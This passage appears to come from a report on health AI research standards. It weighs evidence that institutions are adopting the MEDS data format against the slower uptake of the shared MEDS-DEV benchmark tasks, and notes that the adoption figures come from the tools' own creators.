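There is encouraging evidence that institutions are adopting the MEDS format, but little evidence that they are adopting shared tasks. *MEDS* (McDermott, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported uptake at more than 15 institutions in eight countries. By May 2026, that had grown to 21 institutions in 12 countries, according to Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research*. The same article reports that the standard has supported 27 papers and preprints, and that projects using MEDS needed 33% to 70% fewer lines of code. Writing less code gives researchers a reason to adopt the format even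 if they don't care about reproducibility.

These figures come from the team behind MEDS and count people who use the format, not papers that run the same task. MEDS-DEV, which supplies the tasks, is at an earlier stage, and its results are not yet final, according to MEDS's *benchmark* page. Pollet and McDermott's study makes substantial use of MEDS, ACES and MEDS-DEV together, but McDermott helped create all three. A better test of uptake would be to repeat Bellamy and colleagues' count on papers that use these tools and see how many run exactly the same task.
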